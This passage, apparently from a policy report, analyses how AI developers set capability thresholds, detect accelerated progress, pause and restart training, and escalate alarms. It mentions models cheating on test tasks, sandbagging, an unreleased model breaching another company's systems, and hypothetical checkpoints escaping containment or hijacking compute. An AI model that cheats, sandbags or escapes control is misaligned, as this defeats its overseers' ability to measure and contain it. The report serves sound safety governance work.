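A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two normal years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling the overall rate can therefore require tripling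 the rate of algorithmic progress, the part of the work that AI speeds up most directly.

Anthropic has revised this wording twice since February 2026, when version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. That could mean either faster progress in capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, and described the change as minor. The distinction matters because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress in capabilities. If the twelvefold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff is even roughly right, the company would be far past the threshold under the productivity reading, which it rejected.

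The July revision dealt with a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research, but the overall pace stays constant because something else has slowed down. For example, an index that rose 15 points a year for years without AI might still rise 15 with it, but would now rise only 7 without it. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue. That fits its stated aim of catching the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing this threshold. A separate threshold in the same policy, for AI systems with the access and ability to carry out sabotage, covers some of the danger in such dependence.

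In the July changelog, Anthropic wrote that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For example, after eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated a value of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is 2, so the estimate was not precise enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's comparison period also differs from the policy's baseline, because AI was already helping with research during part of that period.

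### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively. The leading indicator of this is a research agent better than human scientists, and the lagging indicator is several months of generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, each made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

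| Level | What the AI can do | How fast progress becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | Match a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | No speed test |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists | Five times the 2024 rate for several months |

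The LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line objects that the lagging indicator comes too late. At five times the old pace, almost three years of progress would occur in the seven months before the trigger. The post also points out that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. These criticisms are sound, though the leading indicator could in principle be met before the lagging one. The leading indicator has problems too, since OpenAI does not specify how to test for a superhuman scientist and, according to the post, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card named no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

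A company whose research had doubled in pace would be at Anthropic's speed threshold but still well short of OpenAI's Critical speed. The two policies could therefore lead to opposite declarations about the same facts, and a government told only "no threshold crossed" would learn little unless it asked which threshold was meant.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its April 2025 Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

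The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs each dangerous capability level with an earlier "alert threshold", a test score indicating that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests. Because the trigger includes this margin, staff can respond without first agreeing that the model is dangerous. The threshold's value depends on forecasting how far a model can advance between tests, which Anthropic found it could not do with confidence.

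### How long a doubling takes to show

A speed test has a further weakness, which an invented example can show. Suppose a capability index that has risen 15 points a year starts rising 30 points a year. Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer knows the old trend exactly and sounds an alarm when a reading is 4 points, or two standard deviations, above it.

The index rises above the old trend by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, so it reaches the threshold of 4 points above trend after 4/1.25 = 3.2 months. At that moment, a reading is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. A single reading has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm only after 5.8 months from the start.

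In practice the old trend is uncertain too. If the developer calculates the new rate from two readings *T* years apart, the errors in both affect the result, and the rate has a standard deviation of 2√2/*T* points a year. The difference between 15 and 30 points a year then equals two standard deviations when the readings are 4.5 months apart.

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Average of four independent readings, excess reaches two standard deviations | 1.6 months |
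| Single reading, excess reaches two standard deviations | 3.2 months |
| Two readings, difference in rate reaches two standard deviations | 4.5 months |
| Single reading, 95% chance of an alarm | 5.8 months |

Repeated tests help only if their errors are independent. Four runs of a benchmark with the same faulty questions will all be wrong in the same direction. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. When nothing has changed, a reading still crosses the line by chance 2.3% of the time, so a developer that tests monthly has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

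The example also shows what Anthropic gave up by lengthening the interval between tests. If the change begins just after a test, quarterly testing has a 45% chance of catching it at three months. Half-yearly testing can't catch it until six months, when the first test has a 96% chance of doing so. By then the index is 7.5 points above the old trend, equal to half a year of normal progress.

Showing that the rate of progress has doubled takes longer than showing that it has risen at all. After 4.5 months, the developer's estimate of the new rate would be about 30 points a year, but anything from 15 to 45 would fit the readings. The standard deviation of the estimate drops to 3 points a year only after eleven months. A company that waits for proof of doubling will therefore keep acting on the old rate for nearly a year.

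### Results with more than one reading

Sometimes the score is in dispute, as it was when GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of METR's tasks. Suppose a model makes twenty attempts, of which eight succeed honestly, eight fail and four succeed by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the developer counts the cheating runs as failures, 60% if it counts them as successes and 50% if it discards them. The 40% figure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules. For a trigger about hacking, 60% is more relevant, because an attacker does not care about the rules of the exercise. A model that breaks the rules on its own initiative is also a separate concern.

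GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle test, differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model receives and keeps. The model scored 99.9% with a harness specific to OpenAI and 62.7% with a neutral one. Both scores date from the same day, but a trigger set at 80% would have fired only on the first. The neutral harness is better for comparing companies because it gives each model the same help. The higher score should count for more when judging danger, because people who want to misuse a model will build the best tools they can. Anthropic adopted this principle in its 2024 revision, which required tests to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. However, a harness can fit one test so closely that the gain disappears elsewhere, so a developer should check for this before relying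 on the higher score.

A protocol can settle such disputes in advance by stating who has to prove what. When a measurement comes with a range of uncertainty, a strict rule treats a threshold as crossed if the top of the range reaches it, while a lenient rule waits until the bottom does. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. With a threshold of 2, that meets the strict rule but not the lenient one. It also falls just short under a rule that uses the best estimate.

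The strict version is usually called the cannot-rule-out rule. Anthropic adopted a form of it in 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed and gives them a reason to build better tests. But when the tests are weak, the rule fires all the time. In the index example, a developer whose progress had not changed would need 4.5 months of readings to rule out a doubling.

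Anthropic ran into this difficulty in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly beyond Opus 4.5. This was close to what the policy required once a model crossed the threshold, so Anthropic took much of the precaution without declaring that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

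Later that month, version 3.0 replaced the old system. The automated research threshold is now met if Anthropic determines that one of the two tests is satisfied, so uncertainty about the pace no longer triggers anything by itself. It is still enough for automation to be a plausible cause of the doubling. The sabotage threshold also applies once it is plausible that AI systems could do the damage described.

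OpenAI used the rule in August 2026, when it announced after preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, while stressing that it had not yet classified the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that further tests had led to a formal designation by 1 September, so precautions were in place during the weeks when the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. Its framework has a related rule for sandbagging, which means that a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, they may use a conservative upper bound on what the model could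 have scored.

### Graded alerts and triggers that need no test

With a single threshold, a large and expensive response depends on one disputed number. Graded alerts spread the response over several steps. In the break-in example, three successes could oblige the developer to repeat the test within two days, and five could oblige it to suspend training. The cost comparison in the previous section supports starting with a smaller step. If that step costs a tenth as much as a full pause and averts the same loss, the probability needed to justify acting falls from 2% to 0.2%. A repeat test averts no loss by itself, so the lower figure applies only to inexpensive steps that offer protection, such as cutting a checkpoint's internet access.

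Anthropic softened one of its thresholds in this way in 2024. Signs that a model could copy itself and operate independently had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. The revised policy made them a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests and faster preparation. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such intermediate step for automated research, although Anthropic notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. A drawback of graded alerts is that each level gives managers another place to stop and wait.

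Some triggers avoid the measurement problem because they depend on how a company uses a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any model the company deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the model's test scores. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and what those systems can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, ties safeguards to stages of use: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse on release. An auditor can check company records to see whether a model runs research unsupervised, which is far easier than establishing whether it has doubled the pace of progress.

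However, use is a poor guide to what a model might do before it is deployed. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A trigger based on use also wouldn't help if someone stole the weights. Speed triggers can reveal a general acceleration that tests of particular skills weren't designed to detect, but they respond months late and leave room for dispute about the cause. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep improvement in perplexity during 2026 mostly to earlier research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. Under a rule like Anthropic's, that explanation could keep a doubling in the pace of progress from counting as a trigger, and the people best placed to judge the explanation work for the company that would have to stop.

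## What the organisation does once a trigger is met

When a model meets a trigger, it is better for its developer to choose from a list of separate actions whose speed, cost and reversibility it already knows than to stop everything. Stopping everything is simple, but it would halt safety research along with the dangerous work and cut off customers whose use is unrelated to the trigger. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each step.

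| Action | Time to take effect | Main cost | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Minutes | Storage, and another copy to guard | Easy |
| Restrict internal use | Minutes to hours | Staff lose a tool | Easy |
| Tighten access to weights | Hours for permissions, months for new security systems | Slower research | Easy for permissions |
| Delay release | Immediate | Revenue and market position | Easy, apart from the lost time |
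| Withdraw a deployed model | Minutes to hours | Customers' services break | Easy technically, but customers may have left |
| Pause training | Minutes | Idle computers, ground lost to rivals | Training restarts from the last checkpoint |

Staff should preserve records first if they can, because later steps may destroy them. Switching off a server can erase its memory, and many companies delete logs on a schedule. In the break-in example, staff can determine only from the transcripts whether two of the seven successes came from a faulty test. Nobody can recover what the company never recorded, which is why *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls for continuous logging.

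Restricting internal use means cutting a model's internet access, taking away its tools or reducing the number of staff who can run it. This protects against misuse by employees and against harm the model causes on its own initiative. It does not remove code the model has already written or passwords it has already copied, so staff also have to review its earlier work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a deadline for this step. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

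Restricting access to the weights protects against theft by outsiders and employees, but no one can recall a stolen copy. Delaying a release keeps a new model away from people who would misuse it, and is easiest before customers have built on the model. A delay does not address theft or the risks from a model that staff already use for research.

Withdrawing a released model stops further misuse but cannot take back a weapon design that a user has already received. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before many other services depended on them. They worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that customers have built into their own products.

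Pausing training keeps the model from becoming more capable. It also stops anything the model might do during reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks, often with access to tools. However, existing checkpoints remain as capable and as easy to steal as before. The biggest drawback is probably lost time. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That excludes the research delays OpenAI also reported. If a rival's capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 22% during a five-week pause.

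The right response depends on the danger. If a model is attacking other companies' systems during training, staff should stop the run immediately, even though pausing is expensive. If they fear theft, delaying the release would not help.

### Partial restrictions and pausing together

A developer can also restrict a released model without withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted methods that security teams use after computer break-ins. Their "deployment corrections" range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, and include limiting how often people can use the model, removing features and banning high-stakes uses. The developer prepares these steps, monitors for problems, carries out a correction when necessary, and then repairs the model and reviews what happened.

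Two of their invented cases show that a partial restriction is safe only if attackers cannot join the group that keeps its access. In one, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users build AI agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other controls. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to defeat a company's filters faster than staff can repair them. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but realises that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

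Contracts can make any of these steps harder. A company that has guaranteed its customers a minimum level of service may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into such contracts and agreeing on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Their framework covers only models whose developer controls access, so it is of little use once people have downloaded the weights. It also begins after release, but a capability jump may first appear in a checkpoint that only staff can use.

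One company's restriction achieves less if its competitors' models have the same dangerous ability. In a third invented case, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. Its developer shuts it down and asks all other developers to cut internet access for any existing model trained with more than 70% as much computing power, and to release no new model above that limit, until someone has designed a test for such behaviour. This limit would soon be out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a developer could match the dangerous model with 70% of its computing power after about four months.

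In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a standing arrangement called coordinated pausing. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers in the scheme, which pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the capability and put adequate safeguards in place. Pausing together would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but a company outside the scheme would gain on all the members. The members would also have to comply with competition law, which limits agreements between rivals.

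### Anthropic's ladder of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a sequence of restrictions for a model that needed stronger protections than the company could immediately provide. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included a deployment standard to protect against persistent attempts at misuse and a security standard to protect against theft by most attackers, but not the most capable states.

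| Situation | Deployment safeguards missing | Security safeguards missing |
|---|---|---|
| A quick substitute gives the same assurance | Block some responses, use a weaker model for some subjects, or make monitoring more sensitive | Store the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network |
| No substitute is good enough | Withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold | Delete the weights |
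| A new model in training matches or exceeds the restricted one | Training may continue | Pause training until the security standard is in place and sufficient |

The training rule let Anthropic keep developing a model that it could not yet safely release, provided that nobody could easily steal it. The pause would start when the new model matched the old one in effective compute.

Deleting the weights is the only one of these steps that Anthropic could not reverse. It removes the risk of future theft but has no effect on a copy already stolen. It also destroys the best evidence about what the model could do. A company that had spent months training the model would have a strong motive to conclude that some substitute was good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made that judgement themselves, though they had to share their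 plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy required the company to act "promptly" but set no deadline. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

Version 3.0 replaced this scheme in February 2026, including the commitment to pause, which GovAI notes dated from the first version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a narrower promise to delay, which applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. This leaves the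 company free to choose a sensible response, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what would happen if safeguards were late.

### Capability thresholds in China's emergency system

Governments already have emergency systems for events such as floods and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026; first released in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*) fits capability thresholds into China's system. Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases.

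| Phase | What the paper proposes for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Companies set capability thresholds and safeguards, and open channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring for suspicious requests |
| Response and rescue | Companies fix faults, restrict or suspend access, and report to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations without blame, revised policies and regular tabletop exercises |

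The thresholds and tests belong to the first two phases. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the company applies its planned safeguards before anyone is harmed, so the rescue phase may never be needed. Zhang and colleagues compare this emphasis to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. Officials would already know who is responsible for what. O'Brien and colleagues are more useful on how to choose between restrictions after a warning, which Zhang and colleagues cover in less detail.

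The scheme also depends on companies having thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a policy, and recommend that regulators require one.

A government has some options that a developer lacks. The paper suggests that companies renting out computing power could cut off a model that was copying itself from machine to machine. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, no developer could have withdrawn it, because anyone could download it. But regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security.

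### Actions that take longer than the warning

The organisation can only use actions that it can prepare within the warning time. By the margin formula in the previous section, a developer that tests quarterly and sets its trigger at half the dangerous level may have only one month's warning if the doubling time is four months. That is long enough to remove permissions or switch on filters that engineers have already built. Longer projects need a much earlier trigger if the pace and testing schedule stay the same.

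| Preparation time | How far the dangerous level must lie above the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times |
| 6 months | 4.8 times |
| 12 months | 13 times |
| 24 months | 108 times |

A developer would learn almost nothing from a trigger set at a hundredth of the dangerous level, since it might have fired several models ago. Developers therefore have to start projects that take a year or more on the basis of a forecast, before any test result shows that the projects are needed.

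High-security computing is an example. The strongest protection against theft by a foreign state is to keep the weights and the work done with them on an isolated network, with no internet connection. Anthropic included research on such networks among its "moonshot" security projects. In May 2026, the company wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. To free staff for ordinary security improvements, Anthropic also moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September, a delay that alone was longer than a four-month doubling time.

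The outlook had improved somewhat by 19 October. Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had focused mostly on measuring how much productivity staff would lose, and had put off work on the matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon. This is encouraging, but running finished models in isolation is a smaller task than moving a whole research programme there. Storing unused weights on an isolated network, as the 2025 policy proposed, is easier still.

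Even the ordinary security improvements may arrive late. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its target date for the broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027.

Small companies have a harder problem. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes a developer with about 30 employees that worries it might have to stop all its research and put the whole team on security. Painter, METR's policy director, suggests making strong security much cheaper for such companies. Until then, a company that names an isolated network as its response to a trigger has in effect promised to pause until it can build one. It should say so openly, because managers who see the response as a security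 upgrade may not have accepted a pause of a year or more.

### What a restart condition must contain

A restart condition has to state the evidence that would justify resuming, and it should treat false alarms and real capabilities separately. The developer may be able to show that the alarm was false, for example because the test was faulty. If the capability is real, repeating the test will only confirm it, so the developer has to show that its safeguards are now adequate. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model found capable of causing a catastrophe, with extensive tests that ideally involve outsiders. These tests should also check that the repair has not caused new problems. If no repair is good enough, the developer may have to retire the model.

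Someone also has to approve the restart, and no one should be able to approve it alone if the pause is delaying their own product. When a participant in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, for example, an independent safety board could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it paused, or resuming slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Each additional approver makes a careless restart less likely but also lengthens a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

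An expiry date can apply either to the pause or to the permission to resume. If the pause lapses after 30 days unless someone renews it, people who want to resume only have to wait, whereas if the permission lapses, they must keep showing that the work is safe. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. A year is a long time at the current pace of AI progress, so it would be safer for permission to expire after a set amount of growth in effective compute or after a few months, whichever comes first. The pause also needs a deadline for the approvers to give a decision with reasons, so that it does not continue merely because nobody has looked at the evidence.

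Finally, the condition should allow work to resume in parts. In August 2026, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one at a time and gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure systems. It restarted a large training run on 28 August while, according to OpenAI, some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Partial resumption lets a developer test new safeguards on less dangerous work. But staff could obtain one small exception after another until the pause has no effect, so the approvers should keep a list of everything that has resumed.

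### From trigger to restart

The developer in the break-in example could apply these steps as follows. On Friday evening, when the checkpoint completes seven of the ten break-ins, staff copy the transcripts and logs to separate storage. The head of safety suspends training and disconnects the checkpoint from the internet. The security team reduces the number of people with access to the weights from sixty to eight, and the product team puts next month's release on hold.

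Nobody outside the company has the checkpoint, so there is nothing to withdraw. But better testing software might explain part of the jump, in which case the model already on sale could also be more dangerous than the company thought. On Saturday, staff test that model with the new software, and it completes three break-ins, up from one. Three is below the trigger, so they leave the model available and monitor it more closely.

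The transcripts show that one of the checkpoint's seven successes came from a fault in the test, which leaves six valid ones. An outside tester then makes 40 new attempts, and 22 succeed. This confirms that the alarm was not false, so the developer can restart only by showing that it can contain the model.

The security team rebuilds the test environment and has the checkpoint try to escape. When it finds a way out, staff close the gap, restart the count and record 200 attempts without an escape. If the attempts are independent, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of escape is below about 1.5% per attempt. If the true chance were 1%, a training run that gave the model 1,000 such opportunities would lead to about ten escapes. The team would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000.

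The head of safety therefore refuses to approve a restart. She asks for automated escape tests on that scale and for a separate barrier that cuts the connection if the first one fails. In the fourth week, with the new barrier working, she and the board committee let safety tests and small training runs resume without internet access. In the sixth week, after 30,000 attempts without an escape, they approve the main run.

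They also have to replace the trigger. The next checkpoint will almost certainly complete at least five of the original break-ins, so the old trigger would stop the run again without anyone learning anything new. The committee chooses ten harder break-ins, of which the current checkpoint completes one, and sets the new trigger at four. Its approval lapses after eight weeks or when effective compute has grown by half. The release stays on hold because nobody has yet tested whether customers could use the model to break into someone else's systems. The tests so far have shown only that the model cannot easily get out of the company's own systems.

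## Who decides, who is told, and by when

In the break-in example, the head of safety suspends training on Friday evening without asking anyone. Published policies rarely give one person that power outright. A warning usually passes from the evaluator who sees it to a manager, an advisory group, the chief executive and the board, any of whom may be asleep, travelling or unconvinced. The escalation path is this sequence, together with the powers and time limits of each person or body in it. It is usually weakest when somebody does not answer, so it needs a default for that case.

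### From the evaluator to the stop order

An evaluator can normally raise an alarm but cannot stop a training run. Under Anthropic's current policy, staff can report a suspected breach of it, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board hears about all reports quarterly, and promptly if an investigation confirms one that involves a material safety risk.

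This channel is for broken rules, so an evaluator who sees an alarming score but no breach has to go through ordinary management. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) offers a way around management. It protects employees responsible for assessing severe risks if they warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the attorney general would have no quick way to halt the run.

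The fastest published path is OpenAI's, set up in August 2026 for models that misbehave during research. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff, who then have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false, as described in the previous section. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the tool that carries out the order, which cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds. The whole path takes about an hour and does not require reaching the chief executive.

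The default is also sensible, because it calls for a pause when there is doubt. But OpenAI only "expected" its teams to pause, so if nobody answered the page, the job could keep running. Software could prevent that by stopping the job when the 30 minutes ran out. OpenAI's stopping tool already has a similar default, since no research job can get output from a model when the tool is down.

However, this path starts when a model does something wrong. A checkpoint that completes seven break-ins in a test has done what the testers asked, so the result goes instead to the people who decide on thresholds and releases, who work much more slowly.

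### Chief executives, advisers and boards

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, only after deciding.

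One important exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if its case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This check is well placed, because a company in a race will find that argument very tempting. But Risk Reports appear only every three to six months. If the two executives decide to use a riskier model internally between reports, the next report has to explain the decision and assess whether it still looks reasonable. By then, staff may have used the model for months.

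The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and no emergency procedure. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so a refusal should block them. Whether a refusal would block them in practice depends on how secure the officer's job is.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) included an emergency procedure. Normally, the company's Preparedness team sent a monthly report to the leadership, the board, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group's chair forwarded each case to the leadership with a draft of possible next steps. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could request a fast track. The group would then process the team's report "urgently", and the chair would arrange any immediate reaction with the leadership. The framework set no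 specific deadline for the fast track.

By default, the chief executive or a delegate made every decision. The framework let the leadership act without the advisory group, so the group could not "filibuster", but a slow chief executive could still delay a response. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions, but if the leadership had not made one, the board would have had to order a pause itself. The leadership also decided whether to change a model's official risk score, so it controlled whether the company's limits on further development applied.

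The 2025 framework kept the same basic structure, in which the advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review before a model advances to each new stage of use. It said the findings "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so someone has to decide whether to consult the group.

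The board committee has more formal independence. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and covers the whole of OpenAI, including its commercial arm. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety decisions would come before financial considerations. That promise gives the committee firm grounds for overruling the leadership, but it can use them only if it hears of a result in time, and members with other jobs do not monitor test scores continuously.

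Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a Google model reaches an alert threshold, a governance body such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan. A council can bring in people who did not build the model, but it has to meet first. That version sets no deadline for the meeting and does not specify what happens to the model in the meantime.

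| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule or must approve | Stated deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Chief executive or delegate | Board may reverse | None; "urgently" on the fast track |
| OpenAI, security alerts, 2026 | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified | 30 minutes to disprove the alert |
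| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | A governance council | Not specified | None |

Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to complete the tests and the decision within about a month, but the 30 days in the current policy cover only publication. Outside review takes longer. When a report needs it, Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the executives have made their decision, which is too late for an emergency, though they can improve the next decision.

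### Adding up the days

Suppose the developer in the break-in example had no delegated authority and had to take the score of seven through the usual steps. These durations are invented, but none depends on anyone being lazy or obstructive.

| Step | Usual path | With delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| Look for an obvious error | Part of the repeat test | 1 hour |
| Repeat the test | 7 days | During the pause |
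| Draft a report with recommendations | 4 days | During the pause |
| Convene the advisory group | 3 days | During the pause |
| Get the chief executive's approval | 2 days | Needed only to resume |
| Time before training stops | 16 days | About 1 hour |

The main reason to hurry is what the checkpoint might do in 16 days if it is still running with internet access. If it has a 1% chance of escaping each day, the chance that it escapes within 16 days is about 15%, compared with about 0.04% within an hour. A run that saves a checkpoint every three days would also produce five more in that time, each of which someone could steal. The pace of progress is a smaller concern, because with a four-month doubling time, capability grows by only about 10% in 16 days.

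Good organisation can shorten the usual path without giving anyone new powers. Staff can draft the report while the test is running, and the advisory group can keep a weekly slot free. But the repeat test still takes seven days, and METR's figure of one to two weeks for an evaluation suggests this is not pessimistic. Delegated authority saves so much time because the pause can begin before the repeat test confirms the result.

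A protocol is more likely to produce a timely decision if any one of several senior people can act than if all of them must agree. Suppose each has an 80% chance of answering within an hour. If four must agree, the chance of reaching them all is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If any one of three can act, the chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. These figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others'. A shared flight could make all three deputies unreachable at once, so the rota should keep them from traveling together.

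The protocol also needs a default for later steps, in case nobody decides. In the example, the chief executive and the board committee must hear about the pause within 24 hours. If the committee then fails to meet, training should stay paused, because the developer can resume it later but can't undo an escape or a theft. The choice is harder for a model already on sale, because switching it off could also do irreversible harm if, for example, a hospital depends on it. For such customers, the default might be to keep a restricted version running until somebody decides.

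### When one person can give the order

Giving more people the authority to order a pause makes it easier to reach one of them, but also makes a mistaken pause more likely. If three people each have an independent 2% chance of ordering a needless pause after a false alarm, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 6%.

A quick review limits the training time lost to mistaken pauses. If the board committee must examine every order within three days and can lift the pause, four mistaken orders a year would delay training by at most 12 days. That is a substantial loss for a company in a race, but the usual path would leave a dangerous checkpoint running for 16 days after a single real alarm. The case for this arrangement weakens if reviews regularly run late, or if staff start to see pauses as a nuisance and look for ways around them.

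People can also give orders out of self-interest. A manager whose own project needs the same computers gains from stopping the run. An intruder who takes over the head of safety's account could halt a company's research with a single message, so staff should confirm the order over a separate channel after carrying it out. A chief executive who owns shares has an interest in keeping the run going, which is why letting one person stop a run is safer than letting one person resume it.

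Restricting access carries a different danger. In the example, the security team cuts the number of people with access to the weights from sixty to eight. This makes theft less likely, but those eight people now have the company's strongest model to themselves and fewer colleagues who might notice misuse. Anthropic recognises this problem and recommends that companies with models that automate research adopt internal controls that even the chief executive cannot get around. A developer should therefore make the logs of restricted use available to someone outside the group that keeps access.

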